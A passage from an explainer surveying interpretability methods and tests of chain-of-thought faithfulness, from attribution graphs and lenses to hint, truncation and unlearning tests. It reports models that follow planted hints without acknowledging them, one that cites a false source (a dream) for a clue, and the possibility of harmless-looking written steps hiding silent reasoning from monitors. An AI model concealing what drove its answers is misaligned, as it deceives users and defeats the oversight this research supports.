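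Wrong answers might not reveal the difference. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, and a model whose estimate is too low could also answer 85, because 85 ends in 5.

The same features also appear in text that doesn't ask for a sum. One list of scientific references ends with volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model predicts the year 1995. The journal was founded around 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the right year. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A highlight could mark "Polymer" and "36", but the reader would have to guess both the founding year and the addition.

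### How often this works, and what it leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and they say that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas and addition graphs therefore show that explanations of this kind are possible, but not what share of a model's decisions such explanations could cover.

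The replacement is also only approximate. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The error terms in a graph correct for these differences on one prompt, but they have no interpretation. When a request to write malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

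The replacement can also produce the same outputs as the original through different mechanisms. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. A feature's influence in the graph still predicted the effect of removing it reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for effects on other features.

The copied attention patterns leave a more systematic gap. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features that respond to text after "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Graphs of comparisons between two texts may have the same gap, since the model often uses attention to match them.

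Graphs also omit inactive features by default. This matters when the model answers because a feature is inactive, as when a familiar name suppresses the features that would make the model decline to answer.

A strong contribution can also be uninformative. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) built a graph from a model's own components without training a replacement. They tested it on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". Components in the first layer contributed a lot to every prediction. On matched prompts without the task, their contributions stayed much the same, while those of components known to matter fell sharply. A graph is therefore worth comparing with one for a similar prompt that doesn't need the step in question.

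The graph itself is rarely the right format for a reader. Even after weak connections are removed, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. A summary such as "Dallas → Texas → Austin, with a direct link from Dallas to Austin" is much easier to use, particularly alongside the result of the California experiment. But people choose the labels and groups in such a summary, so any mistakes they make will appear in it.

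### Knowing two facts without combining them

A model may know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, yet fail to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Research from 2024 had mixed results. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Yang and colleagues among those who found signs that models can combine facts without writing the middle step, and Biran and colleagues among those who found that models often fail to do so.

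Zhang and colleagues trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts, to study the failures without the complications of ordinary training text. Each fact linked one entity to another through a relation, like "Dallas, state, Texas". The training data included every fact by itself, plus two-step questions, such as "Dallas, state, capital", built from only some of the facts. The researchers then tested the model on new two-step questions.

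| First fact appeared in two-step training questions | Second fact appeared in two-step training questions | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

Success depended only on the second fact. If the model had seen "Texas, capital, Austin" only by itself, it could recall the fact but couldn't use it as the second step.

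Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens and found that the intermediate entity was readable by layer 5, and that the probability of the final answer rose after that. They then replaced the state for the intermediate entity with a state for the same entity taken from a different fact. This usually made the answer wrong early in training but usually didn't later, and accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time as this change. The model had apparently learned a common representation of each entity, which the second step could use regardless of which fact it came from.

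They attribute the failures to the layers learning different functions. When the model sees "Texas, capital" by itself, the lower layers retrieve "Austin" and the upper layers only pass it on. In the two-step question, the lower layers find "Texas", so the upper layers have to retrieve "Austin", which they haven't learned to do for that fact. In line with this, a linear formula could predict the final state from the layer 5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions.

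Two remedies support the explanation, as both substantially improved results on the failing groups. One trained the upper layers further on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The other ran the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could reuse whatever the layers had learned for the first. The experiment is still very different from training a large model on ordinary language, where a fact appears in many contexts, though Zhang and colleagues report that the second remedy also works on real text.

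Zhao and colleagues ran a test similar to the imaginary move to Houston, editing facts in existing models and asking questions that depended on the new facts. After edits with ROME, an older method, GPT-2 XL recalled 61.5% of the new facts when asked directly, but correctly answered only 12.5% of questions with two to four steps. When Zhao and colleagues edited the components that their tracing had linked to the multi-step question, the model answered 49.0% correctly.

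This complicates the Houston test. If the updated model answers "Houston", it probably used Texas as an intermediate step. If it still answers "Austin", it may have associated the question directly with Austin, or it may have used Texas but retrieved the capital from a part of the model that the edit didn't change.

### Right facts, wrong answers

In the failures that Zhang and colleagues reported, the lower layers found the correct middle step, but the model still got the answer wrong. A similar problem affects explanations that mark evidence in the input. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) tested whether a model's mistakes come from relying on the wrong facts.

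Diffusion language models fill in a row of blanks over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. Aswal and Hudelot trained one with 355 million parameters on puzzles about invented categories. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Every jelpus is a tumpus", including some irrelevant ones, and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The correct answer follows from a chain of these facts. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Dallas example, this model writes out a chain along with its answer.

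In one failure, the model wrote a chain from jelpus through tumpus and wumpus to lempus and concluded that Rex was a lempus, but the correct answer was "rompus". If only one of the two options follows from the facts, at least one link in the written chain must be wrong.

The researchers extended integrated gradients to every layer and round. For each token i in the puzzle, they calculated its contribution to the sentence with the correct answer and subtracted its contribution to the same sentence with the wrong answer:

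dᵢ = sᵢ(correct) − sᵢ(wrong)

They then compared the share of the positive values that fell on the facts in the correct chain with the share expected by chance. For example, if these facts make up 40% of the tokens and receive 60% of the positive values, their share is 20 percentage points above chance.

The model solved 286 of 500 puzzles and chose the wrong option in 69. Aswal and Hudelot excluded the other 145, in which it named the wrong person or a category that wasn't an option. The share of positive values that fell on the correct chain was far higher than chance would predict in the successes, and nearly as high in the failures. This share didn't help predict whether an answer was right.

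A highlight based on these scores would therefore look equally good for right and wrong answers. It would mark the relevant facts, but it would mislead a reader who took that as a sign of sound reasoning.

The evidence is limited to gradients from one small model, and the researchers treat such attributions as hypotheses to test by intervention. With only 69 failures, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The sampling is random, and a separate table in the paper reports 275 successes, 64 failures and 161 exclusions. Still, a method's marks can be poor evidence of correct reasoning even if the method rarely fails. Checking the reasoning would also require testing the links between the facts.

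### Unspoken steps as a list of words

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to build and interpret. A more recent method produces something simpler, a short list of words for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the last one:

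readout = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

The new term J_ℓ is a matrix that estimates how a small change to the state at layer ℓ affects the model's final states at the current and later tokens. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts. The result shows which words a state generally makes the model more likely to produce at some point, even if the model doesn't produce them in this case.

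In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a crooked painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine", the intermediate result, and then to "seven", the answer. In the last layers it switched to the rest of "crookedly", and the model wrote neither number.

The researchers had told the model to do this calculation, so the example doesn't show that models take such steps unprompted. The result also depends on the choice of tool. An alternative called the tuned lens, which researchers train to predict the model's output from earlier layers, tends to show the answer without the middle step. Someone who used only that tool might conclude that the model took no middle step.

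Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these readouts affect what the model says. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, "soccer" was prominent in the readout. They then swapped the strengths of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions in the state, leaving the rest unchanged, and the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

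Only a small part of the state has this effect. The researchers split the model's full representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express in words, which accounted for 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the first part put the new word among the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

The readable part of the model's internal state also matters for reasoning. Anthropic reports in its summary of the research that once "France" is present there, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. The model would have to use "Texas" in the same way to answer different questions about the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed this part, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex reasoning.

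A missing word is harder to interpret. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might show "nine" but not "a sum that ends in 5". In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Models can also use information that never appears in the readout. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the next word of a story, the model continued correctly in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the readout only when they asked when the story took place. The model used the tense in both cases, so the word's absence was not evidence that the model had ignored tense.

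## Mathematics, code and logic: when the model writes out its reasoning

On harder problems, models usually write out their steps, called a chain of thought, so a reader seems to have an explanation already. In one algebra problem, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of these owners have at least four. A model writes that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and chooses the option "7.2%". A highlight would mark the two percentages, but the chain of thought also shows how to combine them.

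Unlike a program that a solver runs, a chain of thought doesn't have to determine the answer. The model may have computed 7.2% before writing anything, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with 36 + 59, or copied it from elsewhere in the prompt. Whether the chain explains the answer depends largely on whether the model needed it to reach that answer.

### Why a model might need the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish two reasons a model may write out its reasoning. It may need to do so to complete the task, or it may only tend to do so.

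Models need to write down intermediate results in long problems because transformers, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, have a fixed number of layers. A result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. Suppose a model can do at most four steps in one pass, and a problem has 20 steps that each use the result of the one before. The model needs at least five passes, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least four times. The two steps from Dallas to Austin fit into one pass.

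Even text that a model needs isn't always a good explanation. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could use words in ways people can't decode, or write harmless-looking steps while doing other relevant reasoning silently. They think people can usually follow the chains of current models, because the models learned to write from human text. Training could change this, for instance by rewarding chains that are short or look good. New designs that pass numbers instead of words from step to step could also change it.

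Written reasoning can be accurate even when the model doesn't need it to reach the answer. A model that can multiply 24% by 30% without writing it out may still write down the same multiplication it computes internally. In that case, the text is accurate only because the model tends to write down the steps it computes, which the structure of the network doesn't require.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

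The simplest way to find out whether a model needs its chain is to interfere with it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains per question, with an average of four sentences, and tried four changes:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
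- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question.
- They replaced the chain with rows of dots.

In the television problem, they changed "24% of those" to "20% of those". The model then wrote that 20% of 30% is 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The changed answer shows that the model was using the text, but not that each step followed from the last, since 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is.

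The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The scores in the middle columns are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers interfered. A score of 0 would mean the chain made no difference.

| Questions | Score after cutting | Score after a mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
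| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The answers with and without a chain of reasoning differed in more than 60% of cases on algebra, but in less than 10% on the three sets of science questions. The model could answer 96% of the ARC Easy questions without a chain, so it would have given most of the same answers there without writing out its reasoning.

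A model can use its written reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the chains of thought changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so they must have replaced right answers with wrong ones almost as often as the reverse.

Rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit of a chain of reasoning doesn't come only from having more time to compute. Rewording the chain did little harm to accuracy, so the model's choice of words probably didn't encode hidden useful information.

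Lanham and colleagues used sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers to vary the difficulty. For models of the same size, answers with and without written reasoning matched more often on easier sums. They also matched more often for larger models than for smaller ones. On seven of the eight sets of questions, removing the written reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the largest model. One model can therefore need a sentence of reasoning that another could leave out and still give the same answer. These models date from 2023, and current ones can presumably do much longer sums without writing anything.

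In the mistake test, an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one. A capable model may detect the mistake, correct it and give its original answer, and the test would then count the chain as irrelevant even though the model used it. Lanham and colleagues also found that not all of their inserted mistakes were plausible, though about 80% or more were.

### Planting a hint

These tests change the chain, but they can't find an influence that the chain leaves out. To look for one, researchers add a hint to the prompt that favors an answer the model didn't originally give, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the chain mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues used such a test in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers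 train to write long chains before answering.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They hinted at an answer by giving the professor's opinion, adding a line of data that listed the answer, or marking the option with black squares. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought for switched answers didn't mention the hint. With the data line and the squares, almost none mentioned it.

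Newer reasoning models mention hints more often, but not always where a user would see them. They write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 such models with misleading hints and found 10,506 cases in which a model followed one. In 11.8% of these cases, neither text acknowledged the hint, and in more than half, the answer didn't mention it. When the hint was a professor's supposed suggestion, models mentioned it in both texts 58.8% of the time. When using the hint was unethical, they mentioned it only in the thinking text 62.7% of the time.

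Such figures also depend on how a study decides whether a chain mentions a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a judge based on Claude Sonnet classed 69.7% of chains as faithful, while a combination of keyword patterns and other language models classed 82.6% that way. A chain can include the word "professor" in a final check of the answer without stating that the professor's opinion changed it. Differences of a few percentage points between studies therefore mean little.

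### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that chains of thought often differ from the model's real decision process and that researchers trust them too much. It found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI treated chains as a way to make models interpretable. Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the chain is false. Any short text must leave out most of a model's computation, so the chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

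They tested this by collecting 128 chains for each question. If a model sometimes mentions the hint, they argue, then its absence from one chain may be a matter of selection. They calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those chains that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. If 2 of 10 chains mention the hint, the score is 0.20 for k = 1 and 0.67 for k = 4.

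When the hint was a professor's opinion, the score for Google's Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at 16 chains, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the other hints, more chains barely changed the score. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as a sign that the measure distinguishes incomplete chains from unfaithful ones.

The result is less reassuring for someone who reads a single chain. If every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 87% of chains would omit it, but the score for 16 chains would still be 0.89. The measure shows that a model can mention a hint, not that a given chain explains the answer well.

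Their other experiments support the objection better. When three dots replaced the chains that didn't mention the hint, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so these chains clearly mattered. A causal analysis also showed that a hint can act partly through a chain that never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to list only the facts that favour option A, which might then lead it to choose A.

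In that case the chain is part of the cause, and each statement in it may be true. But a reader would wrongly conclude that the facts decided the answer and that the model would have chosen A without the professor's hint. The chain is incomplete, and an omission is serious when the missing factor would change the answer, as the hint does here by design.

### Clues that take work to use

Most of these hints need no reasoning. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether models' written reasoning shows more signs of hints that are harder to use.

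The researchers used mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of ten attempts, and added a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess. If the model now got a problem right, it must have used the clue. One of the 131 clues was a fake note about a code change, which gave the answer as

`len('Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet consectetur adipiscing elit') + 4002`

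The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4056. A model has to count and add to use this clue, but not to use the professor's opinion.

The researchers measured difficulty by asking each model to solve the clues without a chain. A clue "requires" a chain if the model gives the right solution a probability of 1% or less without one. They then judged the chains by a strict standard, which requires the model to write that it used a clue, and a relaxed one, which also accepts a chain that shows every major step from the clue to the answer.

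Among 21,272 runs in which the models needed a chain to use the clue, the researchers found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Under the strict standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. So the models almost always wrote out the calculation, but they often didn't give its source honestly. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This passes the relaxed standard, although the dream is false.

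That chain is a good explanation of how the model calculated the answer, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose this calculation.

The researchers also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the chain and asked whether the first model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the clue-based answers and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. Even for clues that needed no chain, it detected 99% on average. A chain can therefore show that something is wrong without properly explaining it. False alarms would still be a problem if such cases were rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers depended on a hidden clue, the detector would find about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 380 others.

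The evidence covers only three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. The models often ignored the clues, so the researchers wrote an unusual prompt to make them use the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more. The large difference between easy and hard clues still supports the distinction that Korbak and colleagues make. Tests with simple hints mostly measure a model's tendency to report an influence, not what it writes when it needs written reasoning to solve the task.

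### Unlearning what a step states

If a model gives the same answer without its chain of thought, removing the chain can't show whether it accurately explained the answer. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) describes a test for such cases that changes the model instead of the text.

1. Ask a question with and without a chain, and keep it only if the answers agree.
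2. Take one step of the chain, such as "Rest has a positive impact on health".
3. Train the model briefly to make the important words of that step less likely, while keeping the rest of its behaviour close to the original.
4. Ask the question again without a chain. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful.

The idea is that the model internally used the same knowledge that it wrote out in its chain of thought. The researchers checked that the training had removed the target information and left other abilities largely unchanged. Without these checks, a changed answer might only mean that the training had damaged the model.

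Zaman and Srivastava applied this test to chains that had failed to mention a hint. For Llama 3.2 3B, in every combination of dataset and hint, at least half of the chains they could test contained a faithful step. The same chain can therefore fail the hint test and pass the unlearning test, because it can leave out the professor and still state a fact the model relied on.

Unlearning is a poor test for mathematics and code. Unlearning "Rest has a positive impact on health" removes a fairly specific fact, but unlearning "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072" would make the model less likely to write digits and multiplication signs, which it needs for many other problems. Its answer could then change because it had become worse at arithmetic in general. Changing the written reasoning is still the more practical test here.

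### Do the tests measure the same thing?

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the tests by training models to do well on them. If two tests measure the same property, a model that improves on one should also improve on the other.

Their system, FaithMATE, has a model write several chains for each question and scores them with one test. It then trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The researchers measure the trained model on all six tests. Four of these change the chain by cutting it, adding a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with dots. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares what contributes to the answer with what contributes to the explanation, and the sixth is unlearning.

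Most of the scores are based on how much the probability of the original answer falls. If replacing the chain with dots lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the score is 0.30. For unlearning, the researchers also measure the share of steps that change the answer, so one such step out of four gives 0.25.

The experiments covered Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA and LogiQA. Each case in the table is one combination of model, training method and pair of tests.

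| Test used for training | Test used for checking | Cases with an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four changes to the chain | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The other five tests, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | The other five tests, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| One change to the chain | Another change to the chain, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One change to the chain | Another change to the chain, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

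Training with the unlearning test carried over most reliably. More than a quarter of the cases among the four changes to the chain showed no improvement, even though all four supposedly measure whether the answer depends on the text. Training with added mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases.

A model with a faithful chain of reasoning should change its answer when the reasoning changes, but keep it when only the wording changes. Training a model to be sensitive to every change makes it respond better to changes in reasoning, but can also make it change its answer when only the wording differs. The score for added mistakes doesn't show this problem on its own.

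The average gains were small, at 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for training on preferences. The multiple-choice questions are also easier to score than long solutions or programs. Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the six tests validly measures faithfulness, because nobody knows the models' true reasoning. Their results show where the tests agree, but flawed tests can also agree with each other.

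In one example, a model was asked for a good way to improve health. Before training, it chose a spa trip but wrote that the main benefit of a spa is often aesthetic. After training, it chose the same answer but cited the given fact that rest is good for health. The new reasoning is more consistent with the answer and more convincing, but comparing the two texts can't show whether the model now relies on that fact.

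### Which steps led to the answer?

A long solution may have dozens of steps, many of them checks, repetitions or abandoned attempts. Even if the model needed the chain as a whole, a reader may want to know which sentences decided the answer.

One way to measure how much a sentence affects the answer is to have the model write a different sentence in its place and finish the solution, many times over. If, to use invented numbers, 95 of 100 solutions reach 7.2% with the original sentence and 40 of 100 do with the alternatives, the sentence made a difference of 55 percentage points. This is better than deleting the sentence, because deletion can make a sentence look important when it only repeats an earlier step. Deleting "So the answer is 7.2%" may change the output, but if the multiplication is already there, a model that rewrites the sentence will probably write an equivalent conclusion.

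Repeating this for every sentence takes many runs. Attribution methods need fewer, but when applied to written reasoning, they usually score only how much each part of the prompt contributed directly to each new token and ignore the contributions of the text in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. Its graph connects pieces of text, not internal features.

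CAGE scores the influence of every earlier piece of text on each new one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that the influences on each new piece add up to 1. Then it follows the influence back to the prompt. For the television problem, suppose the graph has these weights:

| New text | "30% own a TV" | "24% of those own four" | List of options | Multiplication step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
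| Multiplication step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| Answer D | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Direct scores for the answer would credit only the list of options. CAGE passes the 0.70 from the multiplication step back to the two facts, so each receives 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 and the list keeps 0.30, for a total of 1. Highlighting based on these scores would mark the facts that a reader expects, and the graph would show that they influenced the answer through the multiplication step.

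Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and report average improvements of up to 40% over direct scores. Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it would miss some effects. In a prompt that forbids commas, for example, the word "commas" should make the model less likely to write one. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified picture of influence, not a description of the model's internal computation.

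### Adding up all the paths

In a longer solution, a fact can influence the answer by many routes. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, include all of them in VTRACE, a method for models that read both images and text. Let Wᵢⱼ be the direct influence of token i on a later token j, divided by the largest direct influence in the whole text. The total influence is

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

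The matrix W contains the direct influences, W² contains the paths with one token in between, W³ those with two, and so on. The number γ sets how much weight longer paths receive, and I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence only runs forwards, so no path can be longer than the text. CAGE's calculation has the same form with γ = 1, but it rescales the influences differently.

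This example uses only three tokens: "24" in the problem, "7.2" in the written step and "D" in the answer. The assumed direct influences are as follows.

| From | To "7.2" | To "D" |
|---|---|---|
| "24" | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| "7.2" | – | 0.6 |

Two paths lead from "24" to "D". The direct one contributes 0.1γ, and the one through "7.2" contributes 1.0 × 0.6 × γ² = 0.6γ². With γ = 1, the total is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and the direct path accounts for 14% of it. With γ = 0.5, the total is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, and the direct path accounts for 25%. The choice of γ affects how important the written step appears, so an explanation should include the value used.

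In one of the researchers' examples, a photo of an officer, the direct scores ranked the part of the image with the officer's cap 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd, because the cap had influenced words such as "wearing" and "badge" in the model's reasoning. The final ranking is plausible because a person would look at the cap.

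Deletion tests provide evidence that VTRACE's explanations are faithful. On one benchmark, Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the image and prompt in order of importance and measured the average probability of the model's original response across the removals. VTRACE scored 0.180 and the next-best method scored 0.204, where lower is better. They tested VTRACE only on models that process images, so its value for proofs or programs is still unknown.

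Neither CAGE nor VTRACE can be used to determine whether the model needed the steps it wrote. If the model had computed 7.2% internally before writing the multiplication, it might still copy "7.2" from the text when choosing the option, and the graph would show a strong connection. Cutting the chain before the multiplication would show that the model could have answered without that step.

### Why a model wrote the wrong token

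A wrong answer often goes back to a single early error, so another approach is to explain that error. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, did this for failures on common benchmarks, mostly with small versions of the Qwen3 model. They looked for the first token at which the output went wrong and for an alternative that would have put it right. Then they explained the difference between the two scores:

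Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

Here ℓ is the score that the model converts into a probability. A difference of 1 means that the model gave the wrong token about 2.7 times the probability of the right one. The researchers excluded smaller differences. Their attribution method passes Δℓ backwards through the network and divides it among the input tokens. Input tokens with a positive share count towards the wrong token, and those with a negative share count towards the right one.

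In one example, the prompt forbids commas, but Qwen3 0.6B writes one where it could have written "and". The heatmap shows almost no contribution from the word "commas" in the instruction. In the larger Qwen3 4B, the same word clearly counts against the comma. The small model seems to have given the instruction too little weight.

A coding example shows the opposite problem. A function has to return the even digits between a and b, even when a is the larger number. The range should start with the smaller of the two, so the model should continue with "(min". But it writes "(a", and the heatmap gives a lot of weight to the same characters in the first line of the function. The model apparently copied them instead of using the example in which a is 8 and b is 2.

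A heatmap is sometimes not enough to explain an error. Qwen3 0.6B was asked to repeat a request and then suggest product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of an opening bracket. The heatmap showed strong contributions for both "First" and the bracket. A graph of the layers showed the contribution of the brackets overtaking that of "First" at layer 16, before later layers added more for "First". The graph shows how the model arrived at the wrong token, but it doesn't explain why the later layers favoured it.

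| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Share usable for the analysis | Average input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent over many steps | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |

For instruction following, agent tasks and code, the heatmap alone was enough to identify a likely cause of the failure in most of the usable cases. The most common one was too little weight on a relevant token. In mathematics, a substantial share of the failures remained unexplained even with a graph.

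In one of these, the model correctly wrote that 1.0175²⁰ is about "1.4", then added a 0 where the next digit should have been 1. A heatmap can mark 1.0175 and 20, which are the right tokens to use, but the error is in the calculation between the input and the output. Tan and colleagues think a more detailed graph might help, because theirs adds up all the numbers in a token's hidden state and can't show separate parts of a calculation. The pathways for 36 + 59 became visible only when researchers separated the state into individual features.

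The percentages in the table describe a selected minority of the failures, about 196 of 926 cases. The researchers excluded a failure if they couldn't find a clear first error, or if no replacement token led to a correct output. This probably removed many cases in which the reasoning was wrong from the start or went wrong gradually. Two people also judged whether a heatmap showed a cause, and a pattern that looks like a cause may not be one. In a separate check, hiding about two of the highest-scoring tokens usually stopped the model from preferring the wrong token, which is better evidence that those tokens mattered.

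None of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters, and most of the failures came from one with 0.6 billion. Larger models may make fewer errors like the forbidden comma and more errors that build up over a long solution, which can't be described as a single wrong token. The altered solution to the television problem already contains two errors. It takes 20% instead of 24% and then matches 6% with the option 4.67%. If a model had made both errors itself, this method would explain only the first.

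## What helps people predict or check a decision

An explanation can help a reader predict what a model will do next or judge whether its current answer is right. An explanation that works well for prediction may be of little use for judging an answer.

Someone who knows that the model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping" can predict its answers, but still has to compare the two sentences to judge whether an answer is right. A reader can check each line of a written proof that Dana gets a free meal, but if the model wrote the proof after guessing, it is little help in predicting what the model will answer for the next nurse.

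### Predicting the next answer

For *Evaluating Explainable AI*, researchers asked 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used data such as a person's occupation to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. There were two kinds of test:

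- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again.
- In the counterfactual test, students saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

The researchers balanced right and wrong outputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct label. Without explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for film reviews and 70.7% for the income data. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations.

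| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME scores for words or facts | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| A short rule that almost guarantees the output | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| A series of edits that changes the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| The most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only the gain of 11.3 points is statistically significant. Similar examples also produced a significant gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test when the researchers combined both datasets. However, they reported 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20.

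The film-review results are too imprecise to show that highlights are useless. The 95% confidence interval for LIME runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. Still, it makes sense that scores would help more with the income data. Every person is described by the same few facts, so a student who learns how much the network relies on education can apply that to the next person. In the film reviews, a word that mattered once, such as "superb", may never appear again.

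Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared more formats but used a language model in place of people. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages, where some questions can't be answered from the passage. Each pair has an original question and a follow-up about the same passage.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the original questions and the follow-ups, and explained their answers to the originals. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to the follow-up, with and without the explanation. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

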